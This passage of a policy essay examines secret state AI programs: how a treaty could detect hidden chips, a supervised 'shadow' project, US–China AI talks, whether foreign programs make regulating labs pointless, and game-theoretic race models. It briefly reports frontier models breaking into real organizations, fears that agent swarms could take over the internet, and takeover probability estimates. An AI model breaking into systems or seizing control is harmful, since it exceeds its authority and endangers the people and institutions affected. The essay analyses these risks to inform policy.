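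A dishonest government could leave its best model off the list and forge the records. A declared model might also be more capable than tests showed, since MIRI concedes in its *Summary* of the 2024 report that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A baseline would still help, because hiding a model, which would otherwise be legal, would require a false declaration that other countries could punish if they discovered it.

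### A laggard with unmonitored chips

A country that is behind when it signs the treaty has a much harder task, because it has to train a new model on chips that inspectors haven't found. Training a new model takes more chips, for longer, than running an old one.

Take a model that needs 5 × 10^26 operations today, about as many as Grok 4. If the requirement keeps falling threefold a year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years, or about 1.9 × 10^25. Assume the country has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the MIRI guess, and uses them at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The training then takes

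$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26} / 3^3}{10{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 4.7 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 54 \text{ days}$$

The same run would take four years if it started today. A cluster that seems harmless when the treaty is signed could therefore become a serious violation within one presidential term.

This calculation assumes that AI research continues at its old pace, which the treaty is meant to prevent. The table shows how the result changes if the ban slows efficiency gains. It also uses the high end of the MIRI guess to cover the unlikely case that one project controlled every chip that escaped. The slower rates are illustrative, but a MIRI researcher has guessed that progress would fall to about a third of its old pace if the 500 most important researchers stopped work. A tenth of the old pace would match the top of Scher's range for research effort, if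 progress were proportional to effort.

| Pace of efficiency gains over three years | Operations then needed | With 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.9 × 10^25 | 54 days | 1 day |
| A third | 1.7 × 10^26 | 16 months | 10 days |
| A tenth | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.9 years | 21 days |
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 29 days |

The ban on research matters greatly if 10,000 chips are hidden, but hardly matters if one project has 500,000, because that many chips could finish the training run in a month even with no further improvement in algorithms. The treaty's success against laggards therefore depends heavily on the true number of hidden chips.

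Several other assumptions favor the cheat:

- The project has the data and skilled staff it needs, and makes no failed attempts.
- It learns about every improvement in methods. Under a ban nobody would publish them, so it would have to make the discoveries itself or steal them.
- The improvements work as well for this run as they did on average. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important ones helped large models more than small ones.
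- The chips work together in one place and don't wear out.

The last of these would be especially difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the country split the chips into sets of 16 to avoid the rules on clusters, it would need 625 separate sites. It would also need a way to train one model across all of them, and the treaty restricts research on such methods.

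Even if a laggard's covert project succeeded, its model would only be comparable to one that xAI released in 2025. Other countries would still have their pre-treaty models, some of them probably better. The laggard would have to continue undetected for years to gain a general lead, whereas a hidden leader already has one when it signs.

### A supervised "shadow" project

If all known frontier research stopped, nobody would know what a covert project could achieve. Some people have therefore suggested that the treaty's officials run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a covert project might have. If the shadow project produced a dangerous model after four years, the officials would know that a covert project might have done so too, and could tighten the limits on chips.

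The MIRI researcher who answered the charge of cheating has mixed feelings about a shadow project. It resembles the authorized break-ins that companies use to test their security, but it could also lead the coalition to build something catastrophic in pursuit of a rival that doesn't exist. If international supervision made such research safe, there would be little need for a halt. The researcher would leave the matter to negotiators.

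A shadow project would also measure only what a cheat could do. Politicians might mistake the result for a forecast, as they did with estimates of Soviet missile production. Officials would have to explain very clearly that the project's success was no evidence that anyone was actually cheating. The project's methods could also leak and help the cheats it was meant to study.

The project would be of little use against a lead gained before the treaty. It would start from the models and methods that countries had declared, so its results would show how far a laggard might have come, but not how far a hidden leader might have come by starting from undeclared ones.

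### The test-ban treaties and the US–China talks

Governments have sometimes reached agreement by banning only what they could detect. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but that treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had settled on better ways to measure the explosions.

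A first AI treaty could follow this example by banning only training runs that need a cluster too large to hide. It would not cover small experiments or most research, so the limit would matter less as methods improved, and negotiators would have to revise it often. This treaty would be easier to sign and verify than MIRI's draft, but it would slow AI development less.

The test bans also let each country keep what it had learned from earlier tests, just as an AI treaty would let a hidden leader keep its model. But atmospheric tests spread radioactive debris that other countries could collect and analyze, so by 1963 each superpower had a fair idea of how advanced the other's weapons were. Training a model leaves nothing similar behind, so two governments negotiating over AI would know much less about each other's starting point.

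The current talks between the United States and China are far from either kind of treaty. The two governments had not discussed AI safety directly since May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that both sides would hold a dialogue, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the aim was to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. The two governments can agree on that aim without disclosing anything about their own programs.

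US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Bessent described the channel as a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

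Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump rejected global rules that might hold the technology back. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

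The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the vaguer Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping such a promise, because an outsider can't tell from watching a military operation whether a person or a model made the decision.

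None of the reported agreements limits training, opens a data center to inspectors or requires either government to declare its own models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing friction over American restrictions on sales of chips, which the MIRI draft would place under joint control. It also reports that the leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

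The exchange on testing could eventually help with a baseline, since two countries that test models in the same way can compare the results. The incident channel is less promising as a source of information about secret programs. If a government's hidden model caused an accident, warning the other side would reveal that the model existed, so the government might prefer to say nothing.

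## The argument that secret foreign programs make regulating labs pointless

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that rules for American labs are pointless because foreign governments will build dangerous AI anyway. Secret programs seem to make the argument stronger, since no regulator can inspect a program it doesn't know about. But public versions of the argument have mostly been about open competition with China, which raises different questions. The argument has some force against rules that would hold the labs back for a long time while a rival is close, but very little against rules on security, testing and reporting.

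### From the 2023 pause letter to Trump's refusal

In March 2023, hundreds of researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking labs for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, WIRED's report on the letter, describes the signers' fear of an "out-of-control race". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the Australian Financial Review that a pause would benefit China. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument against AI safety regulation in general. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his claim that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance.

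Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for Time that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with "no exceptions for governments and militaries". A halt that also binds states doesn't give them the lead, so his proposal avoids Schmidt's objection if countries can enforce it. He suggested tracking all sales of AI chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centers used to break the rules. MIRI later worked out such a plan in detail in a draft treaty.

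Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has opposed a halt for two different reasons. In an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called it impossible, partly because "we have geopolitical adversaries; they're not going to not make the technology". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) rejects the 2023 proposal on the grounds that the models of that time were so weak that researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer.

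The debate returned on July 28, 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Willison, a software developer and blogger. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they went to the government because no lab could risk slowing down alone. Critics still accused them of naivety about China, a charge with some merit according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

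On September 12, Amodei went further, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He also wanted to keep China behind. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips from China and crack down on smuggling.

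President Trump responded two days later by calling the efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote two other statements he made at the time, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a claim that America was "leading China, and all others". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. China's foreign ministry also attacked Amodei's essay, but for "fearmongering" about China.

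| Speaker | Main claim | What the claim assumes about secret programs |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | A pause would benefit China | Nothing |
| Andreessen | Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI | Nothing |
| Yudkowsky | A halt must apply to governments and militaries | States might run them |
| Amodei | Labs should slow down while China stays behind | A state might cheat on an agreement |
| Trump | Slowing down could let China overtake America | None is ahead, since America leads everyone |

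None of these claims depends on a secret program already existing, and Trump's claim is incompatible with a hidden foreign lead. The objection that China would sign a treaty and then cheat does concern secrecy, but it is an argument against trusting treaties, and a country can regulate its own labs without one.

Anyone can check claims about open competition by testing Chinese companies' models. A secret program is much harder to check for, so someone who moves from "China is close behind" to "China may have something we can't see" is making a new claim that needs its own evidence. Companies also have an interest in both claims, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong. Transformer traces the story of a race with China back to 2017. It describes how, a year later, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators who were questioning him about Facebook's handling of personal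 data that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

### Four premises

To conclude that secret programs make regulating labs pointless, someone has to accept four premises:

1. A foreign government has a secret AI program or soon will.
2. Rules for labs don't apply to that program.
3. The rules slow the labs enough to matter.
4. Most of the harm people fear from AI would come from that program.

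How plausible they are depends on whether the program is ahead of the labs or behind them.

| Premise | If the program is ahead | If the program is behind |
|---|---|---|
| It exists or soon will | Unlikely for a general lead, hard to rule out for a narrow one | Quite likely in some form |
| Lab rules don't apply to it | True | True, but they can still affect it |
| The rules slow labs enough to matter | Only if the labs would otherwise catch up in time | Only if the delay uses up most of their lead |
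| Most of the harm comes from it | Plausible | Doubtful |

Several governments surely have some classified AI work, but the argument requires a secret program capable of great harm. To lead in AI generally, a secret Chinese program would need a large share of China's chips or a training method that nobody else has. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but they rely on what outsiders can see, so their conclusion is weaker evidence against a well-hidden project. A specialized tool for hacking or biology could exist without leaving any sign.

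The second premise, that lab regulation can't reach secret foreign programs, is the safest. No American state can inspect a foreign intelligence agency, and even the EU's AI Act exempts defence. But a rule can affect a program without applying to it. If the program depends on copying or stealing the labs' work, a law that makes labs guard their models better will slow it down.

**Speed.** The third premise, that regulation slows labs down, depends entirely on the rule. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans and report incidents, which takes staff time but doesn't stop anyone from training a model. The clearest recent delays came from the Trump administration. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Customers had to wait, but the labs could continue their research.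 Amodei's plan would slow the research too, and he hopes a slowdown could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

If a secret program is three years ahead, regulation that delays the labs by a year puts them four years behind. This matters only if the labs could otherwise have caught up before the program did serious damage. If the program is two years behind, the same delay leaves the labs a year ahead. They would lose their lead only if the program were a year or less behind, or sped up enough to catch them.

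In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks he asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The same questions apply to a secret program, because a state far ahead in hacking could do enormous damage that a state with a slightly better chatbot could not.

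If the secret program is behind the labs, an accident with one of the labs' more capable systems could be worse than an accident with one of the program's. But a hostile government could do more harm with a weaker model than a careful company does with a stronger one, so a lag doesn't completely refute the fourth premise.

Even if all four premises are true, the rules may still be useful. If a secret program accounts for most of the danger, reducing the rest is still worth something. To show that the rules make things worse, a critic would also have to explain how slowing the labs makes the foreign program more dangerous.

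### The argument at its best

A careful critic would argue that the rules are harmful rather than pointless, because the labs protect people from hostile AI. The company that first trains a model good at finding software flaws can help others fix those flaws before attackers find them. If a secret program is months away from the same ability, rules that delay the company by a year could leave hospitals and power stations open to attack. The program's developers might also be more reckless than the labs, since they face no outside scrutiny.

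Secrecy strengthens this version because it makes a slowdown harder to plan. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for slowing American labs even without an agreement with China. Its *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and points out that America could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But officials can respond only to a threat they see, and they might watch Chinese companies' public models, find them safely behind, and keep American labs slow while a secret program overtook everyone.

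There are good replies to this, though not all of them work against a program that is ahead.

*Labs can cause harm whatever their rivals do.* OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organizations in 2026 without help from a foreign government. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) cited these incidents when he called for mandatory rules. State lawmakers called the behavior a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents may be able to take over the internet. A secret foreign program, whether ahead of the labs or behind them, doesn't make such accidents less likely. Criminals can also misuse the labs' products, and thieves can steal their models.

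*Securing the labs slows a program that depends on their work.* ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draw on American work. The estimate starts from computing power. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese labs close about half of that gap by training on American models' answers. ChinaTalk thinks they gain a little more from cheaper data, published research and theft.

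If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on the American labs' own research would shrink their lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts they would lose all of it. The AI Futures Project adds that the labs can't currently keep out the best state hackers, so racing ahead might only give China better models to steal. These estimates are uncertain, but they cast serious doubt on the assumption that slowing the labs leaves a lagging rival's speed unchanged.

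A secret state program that was behind the labs would probably depend on them in the same way, since state hackers already use the labs' models. This reply would fail if the program were ahead and independent, because the program would have little to copy and wouldn't slow down when the labs did.

*Many rules would slow labs only slightly.* In the interview in which he ruled out stopping AI, Amodei asked for safety measures that would slow it "only a little bit" or not at all. Putting outside evaluators in labs and protecting model weights better might meet that description. A much stricter option from the AI Futures Project would make labs devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research they had to publish, leaving 5% for improving their models. An objection to a rule that strict doesn't necessarily apply to the milder ones.

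*Racing may provoke the rival.* Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing increases the risk of catastrophe for the country that does it and makes its opponents more likely to race too. Chinese officials could also cite the NSA's secrecy to argue that regulating their own labs is pointless. If both governments accepted this argument, neither would regulate its labs, and each could point to the other as justification. But a government that was already far ahead in secret would have less need to react to American racing, so this reply is stronger if the secret program is behind or hasn't started.

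### When a rule does more harm than good

Regulating labs can reduce total risk even if it increases the risk from a secret foreign program. Suppose each risk has a score of 10, and a rule cuts the lab risk by 30% but raises the foreign risk by 10% because the labs have less time to prepare defenses. The lab risk falls to 7, the foreign risk rises to 11, and the total drops from 20 to 18.

More generally, if a rule cuts lab risk *L* by a share *a* and raises foreign risk *F* by a share *b*, the total changes by

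$$bF - aL$$

The rule reduces the total risk as long as *F* / *L* is less than *a* / *b*. In the example, *a* / *b* is 3, so the rule helps until the foreign program is three times as dangerous as the labs. With a lab risk of 10 and a foreign risk of 30, it makes no difference, since 7 + 33 is the same as 10 + 30. If the foreign program is more than three times as dangerous, the rule increases the total risk.

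| Case | Lab risk | Foreign risk | Effect on lab risk | Effect on foreign risk | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 10 | −30% | +10% | −2 |
| Very dangerous program that gains from the delay | 10 | 50 | −30% | +10% | +2 |
| Very dangerous program that the rule doesn't affect | 10 | 50 | −30% | 0 | −3 |
| Lagging program, and the rule makes theft harder | 10 | 10 | −30% | −10% | −4 |
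| Long halt with a rival close behind | 10 | 10 | −60% | +80% | +2 |

The third case counts against the pointlessness argument. If a program is so independent that nothing the labs do affects it, slowing the labs can't make it worse, and the rule still removes three points of risk. The rule looks pointless only because that reduction, from 60 to 57, is small relative to the total risk. It becomes harmful only if the labs would have used the lost time to reduce the danger from the program.

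The AI Futures Project supposes, "for the sake of example", that automating AI research at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict risk limits could reduce this to about 40% while America stayed ahead of China. The limits would have to raise the risk from foreign programs by about 35 percentage points to cancel that benefit. Someone who thinks the chance of a takeover is only 1% would reject the same limits over a much smaller increase. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how dangerous people think the labs are.

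The sum also treats every point of risk as equally bad, which people dispute. Rendall and colleagues think losing control of superintelligence could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be terrible but survivable should give a point of that risk less weight. Others may think Chinese dominance nearly as bad as extinction and would weight the two risks almost equally.

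### A model of the race

The calculation takes a rule's effect as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead uses game theory to model how much safety competing developers would give up to win. Its surprising result is that developers can become more dangerous when they know more about each other.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. Teams also have a level of enmity *e* between 0 (they don't mind who wins) and 1 (they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

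Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, they all choose *s* = *µ* / (*en*).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader wins with *s* = *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

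In each case, a result above 1 means complete safety. The first formula comes from balancing two effects. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* / *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1 / *n*, and in those cases the reduction only adds a risk of *ε*. The team stops cutting safety when *se* / *µ* equals 1 / *n*.

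The table shows the chance of a disaster with *µ* = 2 and maximum enmity.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. But more knowledge does not always increase the risk. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability, but 67% if they know everyone's. It is lowest, at 50%, if they know nothing.

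More information about a rival can help or hurt. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a related model to states. It finds, as does *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners to win. Both effects appear in the original model. When two teams have maximum enmity and the leader has a capability of 1, the leader accepts a 50% risk of disaster if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it learns that the rival is at 0, it can take every precaution, but if it learns that the rival is at 0.9, it accepts a 90% risk.

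None of the three cases quite fits a secret program. A state can test the labs' public models while hiding its own, so it knows more about the labs than they know about it. Several of the race model's assumptions are also doubtful. In practice, safety work doesn't always slow a team down, a losing team can still cause a disaster, and the first powerful AI might not settle the race.

The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose a law makes a lab take every precaution, while a rival state chooses how many to take. Each has maximum enmity toward the other, and the state knows both sides' capabilities. The table compares this case with an unregulated race in which both sides know everything.

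| The state's position | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.8 | State wins, 20% risk | State wins, no risk |
| Ahead by 0.2 | State wins, 80% risk | State wins, no risk |
| Behind by 0.2 | Lab wins, 80% risk | State wins, 20% risk |
| Behind by 0.8 | Lab wins, 20% risk | State wins, 80% risk |

If the state is ahead, it would have won without the law, and the law makes a disaster less likely because the lab can no longer force the state to cut corners. If the state is behind, the law lets it win, and a state that is far behind has to take great risks to do so. This second case is the most convincing form of the pointlessness argument, but it applies when the state program lags, while people who warn about a secret lead might expect the opposite. It also depends on a law so strict that it lowers the lab's capability by a full point, half the range. If the lab was otherwise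 taking full precautions, a law that lowered its capability by 0.1 would change the winner only if the state were less than 0.1 behind.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in a game aren't governments or labs, but if labs respond the same way, a false report of a secret foreign lead could make them less careful.

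An intelligence agency that finds a secret program therefore has to decide whom to tell. If the program is far behind, publishing the evidence could ease the pressure on labs to race. If it is close, publishing could lead the labs to cut corners, though officials could still warn the people who defend networks. The agency can't publish only the reassuring findings, because the labs would soon learn to take its silence as a sign that a program is close.
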